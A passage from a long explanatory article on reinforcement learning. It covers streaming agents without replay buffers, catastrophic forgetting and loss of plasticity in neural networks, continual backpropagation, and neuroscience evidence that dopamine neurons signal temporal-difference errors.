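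They also removed one ingredient at a time. A simulated humanoid depended heavily on layer normalisation and input scaling, and a four-legged robot called Ant became unstable without the optimiser. In the Atari game Frostbite, removing the traces, reward scaling, input scaling or layer normalisation severely hurt performance. In Enduro, a racing game, only removing the optimiser made much difference. The ingredients therefore protect against different problems, and these tests don't rule out a simpler recipe.

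### A slippery floor and a very small computer

A buffer can also hurt an agent when the world changes, because it still holds experience of how things used to be. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by switching the floor under the simulated Ant between high friction and almost none every 2 million steps, without telling the agent. Their streaming actor-critic, Stream-AC, recovered each time. On all eight returns to a floor, it ended up performing at least as well as it had on its previous visit to that floor. SAC learned to walk on the initial floor, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. PPO avoided a collapse but did not show the same steady improvement as Stream-AC.

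Elsayed and colleagues point out that stale memories can't fully explain SAC's poor performance. SAC's buffer holds a million transitions and each floor lasted 2 million steps, so by halfway through each period the buffer contained nothing from the old floor, yet SAC still did badly. Smaller buffers helped SAC on some floors, but it never came close to Stream-AC's performance. SAC may have gradually lost its ability to learn, but the results don't establish that. Elsayed and colleagues also leave open whether Stream-AC remembered each floor or quickly relearned it, and whether its advantage came from having no buffer, from the Stream-X ingredients or from both. Giving the same ingredients to an agent with a buffer would be one way to investigate the source of that advantage.

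The same algorithm also learned on a physical version of Ant. Over about ten hours, the robot got better at facing a chosen direction while people and other robots moved around the laboratory. This is closer to an animal's circumstances than an Atari game is, although the robot still returned to a random starting position every two minutes.

In another test, Elsayed and colleagues ran both the game Pong and the agent learning it on a circuit board of 4.5 by 2.5 centimetres. The agent needed about 70 kilobytes for everything it carried from one step to the next, whereas a million of its small screen images would take up about a gigabyte. Over a run of 500,000 steps, its win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to about 97% in the last 50,000. The opponent was not strong, since the agent achieved that early win rate while choosing at least 80% of its moves at random. But the experiment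 shows that a network can learn from images on a device with no room for a large buffer.

### Later work on streaming

Stream-X limits how far each weight moves, but the same movement can change the network's output a lot in one situation and very little in another. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, start from the output instead. They decide that each update should remove a fixed fraction η of the TD error, and then calculate the step size that should do it:

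α = η / (squared length of the gradient)

If η were 0.5, Phil's step size would stay at 0.5 for milk and fall to 0.25 for tea. His first scalding would then halve both errors, as intended, lowering the value of tea from 1 to 0 instead of −1, and the value of milk from 1 to 0.5 instead of 0.

This calculation is only approximate for a deep network, but in tests without traces on three simulated robots, 98% of the changes in value were between about 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended size. The method also depended less on other safeguards. Without reward scaling, it scored 5,423 on Ant, compared with 558 for the 2024 version of Stream-AC. But it doesn't control how an update affects other estimates. Phil's estimate for milk still falls when he burns himself on tea, and Sharifnassab and colleagues list such side effects as an open problem.

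Other researchers dispute how much streaming depends on specialised methods. Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu (2026), in *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, found that the updates of DQN and a related algorithm, C51, perform well without stored experience. On 55 Atari games, C51 was competitive with the streaming Q-learning algorithm from 2024. They attribute good performance to limiting how much any one error can change the network and to adjusting for how variable each weight's updates are. The optimiser Adam provides this adjustment. Their own algorithm, which combines it with traces, scored nearly twice the human baseline. The DQN result conflicts with the near-zero score in the table and suggests that the stream barrier depends partly on details of the optimiser and the objective. The barrier is still a difficulty, because a standard algorithm can fail completely if those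 details are wrong.

Streaming also wastes information, since the agent uses each transition once and discards it. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) got more out of each transition by also training the network to predict its own internal description of the next five situations. On 26 Atari games, this raised one streaming algorithm's median score from 2% of the human level to 46%. Their agents keep five recent situations, so they are not strictly streaming. But in a version of DQN, a five-transition buffer without the predictions helped much less than the predictions did. The result fits Sutton's view that an agent should learn from everything it senses, not only from reward.

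An agent that can't see everything relevant has to remember some of the past, such as where it left the milk. The usual way to train a memory is to store a sequence and work backwards through it, which a streaming agent can't do. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a running calculation of how each weight has affected the memory so far. This would be far too slow for most networks, but the paper uses one in which each memory unit feeds back only to itself. In one test, an agent saw a cue and had to repeat it later. Other streaming methods failed when the delay went beyond 16 steps, while this one stayed near the maximum score up to 48. It was less reliable on simulated robots with some sensors hidden, where it did worse than a batch algorithm in most cases and once failed to learn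 at all.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested whether streaming could help a trained robot adapt to damage. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a goal with ordinary batch training, then switched to streaming. When they jammed one of its legs, its success rate without further learning was 6%. The best streaming variant reached 97% at its peak, compared with 49% for batch PPO. It also did much better on a slippery floor or when the goal moved. However, these are the best results from repeated tests, and the average success rate on the slippery floor was only 28%. On a cube-pushing task, the best variant reached 78%, but all the variants then declined to around 20%.

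Adam was the worst of the streaming optimisers in these robot tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gogianu and colleagues, because the version with Adam had no traces and they credit a combination of properties rather than Adam alone.

Vitchutripop and colleagues taught these robots to walk with batch training rather than from a stream, because learning such tasks one step at a time from scratch is difficult and inefficient. A newborn gazelle doesn't learn to run from scratch either, but its head start comes from evolution rather than from replaying stored experience.

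### What the hippocampus replays

Animals learn from past experience as well as from what is happening at the moment. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, contains "place cells", each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded these cells in rats and found that cells that fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together in its sleep afterwards than in its sleep beforehand. Albert Lee and Wilson later found that cells fire in the same order in sleep as on the original run, but about 20 times faster.

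Replay also happens while animals are awake. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that when rats paused at the end of a track, their place cells often ran through the route they had just taken in reverse. This order would be useful for temporal-difference learning. In the three-state chain from earlier, one pass left V(C) at 0.5 and the other two values at 0. Replaying the step from B to C and then the step from A to B would raise V(B) to 0.225 and V(A) to 0.10. Without replay, V(A) took three passes to reach 0.10. Consistent with this, Ellen Ambrose, Brad Pfeiffer and Foster reported in 2016 that reverse replay became more frequent when they increased the reward at the end of a track, while forward replay did not.

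These recordings don't show that replay causes learning. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues found better evidence by using electrical stimulation to interrupt ripples, the short bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs, while rats rested after training in a maze. These rats took longer to learn where the food was than rats that received the same stimulation at other times. But the stimulation disrupted everything that happens during a ripple, so the experiment can't prove that losing the replayed sequences slowed learning. It also doesn't show that the brain uses these sequences to correct value estimates. The sequences may instead help to store memories elsewhere in the brain or to plan the next route.

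Hippocampal replay differs from DQN's buffer. DQN draws single transitions at random, while the hippocampus tends to replay short sequences, and reward affects which ones. DQN replays exact copies of what it stored, but Elsayed and colleagues note that models of biological memory involve transformed versions of experience. Animals also sometimes replay things that never happened. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found that rats' place cells sometimes traced routes through a maze that the rats had never taken. In a 2019 study by Yunzhe Liu and colleagues, people learned a rule for ordering pictures and then saw the pictures in a scrambled order. When they rested, their brain activity ran through the pictures in the order given by the rule, not the order they had seen.

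Unlike a rat, then, a strictly streaming agent cannot learn from an event again after it is over. An agent with a standard buffer can, but only by retrieving exact records. Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, may be a closer match to the rat. The University of Alberta slides list it as a forerunner of experience replay. A Dyna agent learns a model of what its actions lead to, then updates its values from steps imagined with the model as well as from real ones. Elsayed and colleagues, whose agents have no such model, suggest learning one from the stream as a next step.

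## Can a neural network keep learning for a lifetime?

The physical Ant robot learned from its own stream of experience for about ten hours, whereas people go on learning for decades. A network that tried to learn for that long would face two problems. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. If this happened to Phil, learning to make omelettes would make him worse at making porridge. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Phil would then still make good porridge, but he would never learn to make omelettes.

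Developers usually avoid both problems by ending training before they release a network. When they later have a lot of new data, they commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*), something nobody can do with a person.

### How new lessons overwrite old ones

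Phil forgot what he knew about milk when his first cup of tea changed a weight that the two drinks shared. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the same effect when they taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. It lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. They also gave a network a memory task that psychologists had given people in 1959, in which they learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues but different answers. After mastering the second list, people could still recall about half of the first, but the network lost practically all of it.

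The shared weights that cause forgetting also allow a network to generalise. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning*, describe this as a central difficulty for fast learning. If different situations share fewer active units, new learning disturbs less of what the network learned before, but also carries over to fewer new situations.

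### How a network stops being able to learn

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested for loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave a network a long sequence of tasks, in each of which it had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in scores would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Forgetting couldn't explain a fall, because each test covered only the pair the network had just trained on.

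The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Some of the step sizes tested delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

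In another test, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while it kept training on the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it started to fall behind a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

Reinforcement learning can cause the problem even when the world stays the same, because the agent's changing behaviour changes what it experiences. Dohare and colleagues trained the simulated Ant with PPO on a floor with constant friction for 50 million steps. The Ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

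To find out what had changed inside such networks, they used 800 tasks made from pictures of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task. Three changes accompanied the decline:

- Some units stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every picture, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so training can't revive it. Up to a quarter of the units died in this way.
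- The weights grew. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some changes and insensitive to others, so no single step size suits them all and learning slows down.
- The units became redundant. If ten units always rise and fall together, they give the next layer no more information than one.

The researchers measured redundancy with the effective rank, exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is the share of a layer's activity along one independent direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network with a low effective rank may do its current task well but be a poor starting point for the next one.

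These changes don't fully explain the decline. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, increased the loss of plasticity without making any of the three measures much worse.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network has small, varied random weights, and training gradually uses up this variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back. After each ordinary gradient update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

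1. It updates a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 2 through weights of 0.1 and −0.3 currently contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.
2. It counts the units that have gone without a reset for longer than a set number of updates, such as 1,000. New units need this protection because they start with a usefulness of zero.
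3. It multiplies that count by a tiny replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. With 512 units and a rate of 0.00001, the total reaches 1 after about 200 updates.
4. It then resets the least useful of the eligible units. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero, so the replacement adds nothing to the network's output until training finds a use for it.

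With this change, networks maintained their plasticity on the ImageNet tasks and no longer fell behind retrained networks as the number of object types grew. The Ant kept improving for all 50 million steps, though this version also included a small penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough for lasting learning, which also needs a random component, but their own results are a little less clear-cut. On the ImageNet tasks, the penalty on large weights was enough by itself to keep performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks, though it only partly solved the problem on the scrambled-digit tasks.

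### What later work found

Larger networks lose plasticity later, but the evidence so far suggests that size won't prevent the loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned more slowly. The 5-million-weight model declined from the first round and an 83-million-weight model from the seventh. A model with twice as many weights took about 1.8 times as long to start declining. By extrapolation, they predict that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. But the effects were small, and the prediction goes well beyond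 the sizes they tested. Neither inactive units nor growing weights consistently tracked the decline.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the problem by switching tasks abruptly. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for images, with new labels for each task. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. When the labels changed in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They think small changes let the weights follow a slowly moving solution instead of getting stuck far from the new one. This matters for the comparison with people because much of human life changes gradually.

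But sudden change can't be the only cause. A small network also declined when Dohare and colleagues flipped only one bit of its input at a time, and the Ant declined on an unchanging floor. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' three smallest models became slower at learning even when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

Researchers also disagree about resets. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports that replacing whole units can destabilise long runs of reinforcement learning. Its method resets each unit only partly, depending on how useful the unit is, and avoided collapse over 400 million steps on a version of the Ant task. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve a standard algorithm on simulated robots in gradually changing conditions, and suggests that keeping old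 skills was the harder problem there. Vitchutripop and colleagues found that continual backpropagation could help their streaming robots adapt to damage and other changes, but they did not test whether the robots retained the ability to walk normally.

### Does a big world require endless learning?

Developers might avoid these difficulties by training a network and then stopping, but Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, introduced earlier, implies that stopping has a drawback. In many problems, according to Amii's summary of a talk by Javed (2023), the agent is too small to represent the best value function or policy. If it stops learning, it is left with an approximation that suits some parts of the world better than others.

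Suppose Phil divides his time between two flats. The highest toaster setting has a return of 1 in one flat and −1 in the other, where it burns the toast, and he can keep only one estimate of that return. The best fixed estimate is 0, which is wrong by 1 every morning. If he keeps learning with a step size of 0.5, his error is about 2 on the first morning after a move, then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The squares of these errors add up to about 5.3, while the fixed estimate's squared error is 1 every morning, so continued learning gives a smaller total if he stays in each flat for at least six mornings at a time.

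Phil benefits from continued learning even though the toasters never change, because he can't represent both of them and he stays in one place for a while. If he chose a flat at random every night, continued learning would make his estimates worse, with an average squared error of 1.33 instead of 1. The argument therefore depends on both the size of the world and the agent's experience coming in stretches long enough to make adaptation worthwhile.

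A bigger agent could keep one estimate for each flat and stop learning. Sutton and Javed argue in the Sequoia Capital podcast that even a bigger agent would always have more to learn, because two equally complex systems can't contain complete models of each other. That is true, but Phil may not need a complete model of his neighbour to predict when she will complain about the smoke.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic one, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. According to the latter, as models grow and train on more varied data, their internal descriptions of the world become more alike and approach the structure of reality. If so, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds might work in the real one without further learning.

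One could also accept the big world and still doubt that the weights must change. Phil could write his current estimate in a notebook and correct it each morning by a fixed rule, and he would adapt just as well without changing any weights. A large language model can do something similar when it adapts to the text in front of it. Javed accepts that such a model can respond to new context but says that its weights must be able to change too. The toaster example shows only that something in the agent has to change, so it can't settle this. The answer depends on whether a notebook can hold what the agent will need, and whether the fixed rule can make good use of notes about things unlike anything in training.

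Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues proved part of the argument in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). They model the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its world, so the world is always larger than the agent. They prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could have, provided that its objective is a quantity they call interactivity. In practice, they measure interactivity by comparing the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning. A predictor that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the proof doesn't show that an agent seeking food or money would also do worse if it stopped.

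Experiments could help, but Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing test environments often change in unnatural ways and don't capture the position of a small agent in a much bigger world. Such an agent must choose what to take in, keep and discard, so some forgetting would be part of doing well.

### Oak Lab's proposed cure

In the 2026 podcast about Oak Lab, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposed giving every weight its own step size and letting the network learn those step sizes, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. He also proposed continually generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does.

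Separate step sizes would have helped Phil with his tea. Before he scalded himself, the weight for pouring any drink was 1 and the weight for hot drinks was 0. Suppose long experience with milk had reduced the first weight's step size from 0.5 to 0.05, while the second's stayed at 0.5. The same error of −2 would lower the first weight by only 0.1, so milk's value would fall to 0.9 instead of 0. The hot-drink weight would fall to −1, giving tea a value of −0.1. As he drank more tea, its value would approach the correct −1, while milk's would stay above 0.8. But if all drinks became unpleasant, Phil would be slow to learn this from milk alone. The network has to learn which weights will need to change, and past experience may be a poor guide to that.

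Earlier studies suggest that the approach can reduce forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent on ten Atari games and slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier games. The agent learned to play several of the games well, but it did not match ten separate agents that each learned one game. In 2024 Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood protected useful weights and added random changes to less useful ones. Their networks kept improving over long sequences of image tasks, while many other methods got worse.

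Neither study demonstrates a solution, and Sutton and Javed presented no results from Oak Lab. The evidence for continual backpropagation is mainly about plasticity. In the test with 100 kinds of object, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Sutton said he hoped to achieve the combination in the next couple of years. Javed added that developers could not simply apply it to an existing language model, because the network would have to learn its step sizes from the start.

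### Does learning from reward cause less forgetting?

The source of the training data also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal taught language models new tasks, including mathematics and using software tools. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities.

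They attribute this to how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it will reward A about 20 times as often as B and mostly make A more common. If the example answers all use B, supervised training pushes the model towards a method it almost never used. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of this change in behaviour, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. In a small test, they also constructed example answers that required the least possible change. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reward itself does not explain why reinforcement learning protected the old abilities.

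Howard Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and attributed the advantage to training on the model's own answers. But Jiacheng Lin and colleagues reported in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) that a smaller step size removes much of the damage from supervised training. The models in these studies started with a great deal of knowledge and needed only small changes. A reinforcement learning agent that learns a series of very different games can still forget the old ones.

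### How people keep old skills while learning new ones

Timo Flesch and colleagues compared people and neural networks in a 2018 study, *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*. Participants learned by trial and error which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden, and the number of branches mattered in the other. Some people practised one garden for a long time before moving to the other (blocked training), while others practised with the gardens mixed together (interleaved training). The people who had trained in blocks did better on a final test that mixed the gardens. Standard networks forgot the first garden if they trained in blocks, so they needed interleaved practice.

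Unlike the networks, the participants had seen trees before. People who already tended to judge the similarity of trees by leafiness and branches gained most from blocked training. Networks also forgot less if they first learned to describe pictures of trees without being told anything about the gardens. So part of the difference came from prior knowledge of trees. The experiment was also short and had only two rules, and the garden always showed which one applied. People sometimes learn better from interleaving. In 2008 Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork found that people were better at recognising an artist's style in new paintings if they had studied several artists' work mixed together.

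Complementary learning systems theory is one explanation of how the brain limits forgetting over longer periods. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns individual events quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns that capture what many events have in common. The hippocampus can later reactivate a new memory, as in the replay described earlier, so that the neocortex learns it a little at a time among older ones. McClelland and colleagues showed why this gradual mixing matters with a network trained on facts about birds and fish. When they then trained it only on penguins, which swim and can't fly, it made more errors about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the other animals prevented this.

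The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. He could form hardly any new memories of events, but he kept many from his childhood. But the division between fast and slow learning is less strict than the theory first suggested. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where to find several flavours of food could learn new locations in a single trial. Two days later, the rats no longer needed the hippocampus to remember those locations.

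Rawlinson and Kowadlo built an artificial version of the two systems. Their agent plays a mouse that meets 24 kinds of animal, plant and object in a garden and must decide, for example, whether to eat them or hide. A fast memory learns the value of each action by Q-learning, and it can query a language model about what the mouse sees, such as whether it has a long tail. The fast memory learned new cases without disturbing old ones, while the language model handled generalisation. But the language model never changed, so the experiment doesn't test how a slow system could absorb new knowledge over a lifetime.

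People can lose even a first language. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues studied adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between ages three and eight. The adoptees could not pick out Korean sentences from those in other unfamiliar languages, and brain scans showed no sign that they responded to Korean differently from native French speakers. Some trace of the language may survive, though. In a 2017 study by Jiyoun Choi and colleagues, Korean adoptees in the Netherlands learned to pronounce Korean sounds better than Dutch people with the same training did.

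The ability to learn also changes with age. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that closing one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months left it nearly blind in that eye, while doing the same to an adult cat did not. Other abilities can still change much later in life. Javed gives the example of adults who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

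Sensitive periods such as the kitten's resemble loss of plasticity, but the cause is at least partly different. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to break down molecules that surround neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye then changed the rats' visual responses, as it does in young animals. The adult brain had kept some ability to change, which those molecules had been restricting. A dead unit in Dohare and colleagues' networks, by contrast, receives no gradient, so ordinary training doesn't update its weights.

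## Does the brain learn from reward by the same algorithm?

Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have argued that certain midbrain neurons release dopamine to send other parts of the brain the TD error, which measures whether things are going better or worse than predicted. Most of the evidence comes from mice and monkeys that learned to expect a drink after a signal, a much simpler task than everyday human activities such as making breakfast.

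### Bursts and dips

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses the TD error to explain recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have come.

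Neuroscientists call the gap between received and expected reward the reward prediction error. The TD error, δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S), is one version of it. Suppose the juice is worth 1. Because the delays are only about a second, γ can be 1 for simplicity.

| Event | R | V(S′) | V(S) | δ | Neurons' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light comes on after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | burst |
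| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

The light still causes a burst after training because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. To reproduce the timing of the dip, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the light starts a series of internal signals, one for each moment since it appeared, much like the chain of situations A, B and C. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of time in this way. The neurons also respond briefly to new and striking things that bring no reward, which the formula doesn't account for.

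Later studies found a closer match. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that when monkeys worked through a task with several steps, the responses of dopamine neurons closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and its prediction. *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* reports that activity in the same part of the human midbrain fitted a TD error when shapes on a screen predicted 40 pence or nothing. The human evidence is less direct because brain scans measure blood flow rather than dopamine.

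To test whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings can't show, researchers use optogenetics. They genetically alter neurons so that light shone on them makes them fire. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then added a light as a second cue. Rats, like the rabbits in the blocking experiment, normally learn little about the added cue. When the researchers made dopamine neurons fire as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about it. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2020) reviews several experiments of this kind.

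### Neurons that make different predictions

Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as fairly uniform, and their model has one prediction error for the whole brain. More recent work suggests that differences between these neurons carry useful information.

Learners can differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A learner that uses the same step size for both kinds of surprise ends up with a prediction around 0.5. If its step size is three times as large for good surprises, its prediction settles around 0.75, where an upward correction of 3 × 0.25 balances a downward one of 0.75. If its step size is three times as large for bad surprises, its prediction settles around 0.25. If the reward were always 0.5, all three predictions would settle at 0.5. The three predictions together can therefore distinguish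 the gamble from the certain reward, even though the average reward is the same in both cases.

DeepMind researchers had used this idea, called distributional reinforcement learning, to improve agents that play Atari games. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues then looked for it in recordings from mice that received rewards of varying sizes, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020). Neurons differed in the reward size at which their response changed from a dip to a burst. Those that switched at larger rewards also tended to respond relatively strongly to good surprises, as the algorithm predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in part of the primate cortex.

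Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how steeply they discount future reward. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) taught mice that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest wait, while the responses of others fell gradually as the wait grew. Across 50 neurons, the estimated discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers also recorded 43 of these neurons while the mice approached a reward along a virtual corridor. The neurons' estimated discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task.

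Neurons with different discount factors can together distinguish the size of a reward from its timing. Suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.9 per second and another has 0.3. A reward of 1 that is one second away has values of 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. At two seconds, the values are 0.81 and 0.09, a ratio of 9. Doubling the reward doubles both values but doesn't change their ratio, so the delay can be worked out from the ratio.

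The average of these two neurons' values also falls by 40% in the first second but by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth. People and animals discount in roughly this way, steeply at first and then more gradually. A single discount factor can't produce this pattern. However, Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the neurons' discounting and the discounting they estimated from the mice's licking.

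In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), Margarida Sousa and colleagues model the neurons as jointly learning which combinations of reward size and delay are likely. The discount factors in this study were much higher, at about 0.9 per second. A reward ten seconds away counts for 35% of its size at 0.9, compared with 0.3% at 0.56.

Either figure makes the founder's ten-year payoff much harder for TD learning to explain. Even at 0.9 per second, a reward ten minutes away is worth practically nothing. People may discount more slowly than thirsty mice, but not by a factor of millions. If human dopamine neurons work on a similar timescale, something else has to make signs of progress valuable to the founder, such as an explicit plan or other people's praise.

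### A circuit that subtracts

To compute a TD error, the brain has to compare the value at one moment with the value a moment earlier. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for where this happens. They suspected a connection to the dopamine neurons from the striatum, a deep brain region whose activity is related to value. They focused on D1 neurons, striatal cells that carry one type of dopamine receptor.

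The researchers used optogenetics to make D1 neurons fire in seven patterns while recording dopamine release and the firing of dopamine neurons. The patterns included steady pulses at different rates, pulses that sped up and pulses that slowed down. The mice had not learned to associate the stimulation with anything, and no reward followed it.

If the D1 neurons' firing represents value, TD learning with discounting predicts an error that stays below zero while the value is steady above zero. Suppose the value jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a few seconds and drops back to 0. With a discount factor of 0.53 and steps of one second, the TD error is 0.53 at the jump, 0.53 − 1 = −0.47 during each steady second, and −1 at the drop. A circuit that measured only change would give 1, 0 and −1, so the steady period distinguishes the two.

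The dopamine neurons behaved like the TD error. They fired a burst when a steady train of stimulation began, stayed below their normal rate while it continued, and dipped when it ended. Stronger stimulation lowered their firing further during the train. The downward ramp caused a large burst followed by a long dip, and the upward ramp caused a small rise and then a large dip when it stopped. The bursts were surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. One explanation is that D1 neurons inhibit other cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons.

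Campbell and colleagues summarised the results with a linear filter, a formula that adds up recent D1 activity with a positive weight for the latest moments and a negative weight for slightly earlier ones. On data they had not used to fit it, the filter accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release and 69% of the variation in the neurons' firing. A filter without the subtraction did not fit well enough, and repeating the subtraction didn't improve the fit. On this account, the balance between the filter's positive and negative parts sets the discount factor. Fixing the discount factor at 1, which leaves only the rate of change, made the fit substantially worse. The best estimate of the discount factor was about 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues measured by a completely different method (the two studies share a laboratory).

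Another experiment tested whether dopamine can change what the D1 neurons represent. The researchers replaced the usual drink of water with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, which followed one odour 75% of the time. Over days of training, the D1 neurons came to respond more to that odour. The dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour and a dip when the stimulation did not follow. These changes were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The circuit also seems to matter for natural rewards. When the researchers silenced this part of the striatum with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the predicted water itself. Their response to unexpected water did not change. Lowering V in the TD formula would have the same effects.

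This is the most direct evidence so far that the brain computes a temporal difference, but it comes from artificial stimulation in mice whose heads were held still. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Kauê Costa says the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit also changed the animals' choices.

### Fewer rewards, further apart

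Most models of animal learning multiply the error by the same step size on every trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that this assumption is badly wrong.

Researchers played a short tone to thirsty mice and then gave them a little sugar water. The wait between one reward and the next tone varied by group. The researchers counted how many pairings of tone and reward each group needed before the mice began to lick when they heard the tone, before the reward came.

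| Gap | Pairings needed | Pairings × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

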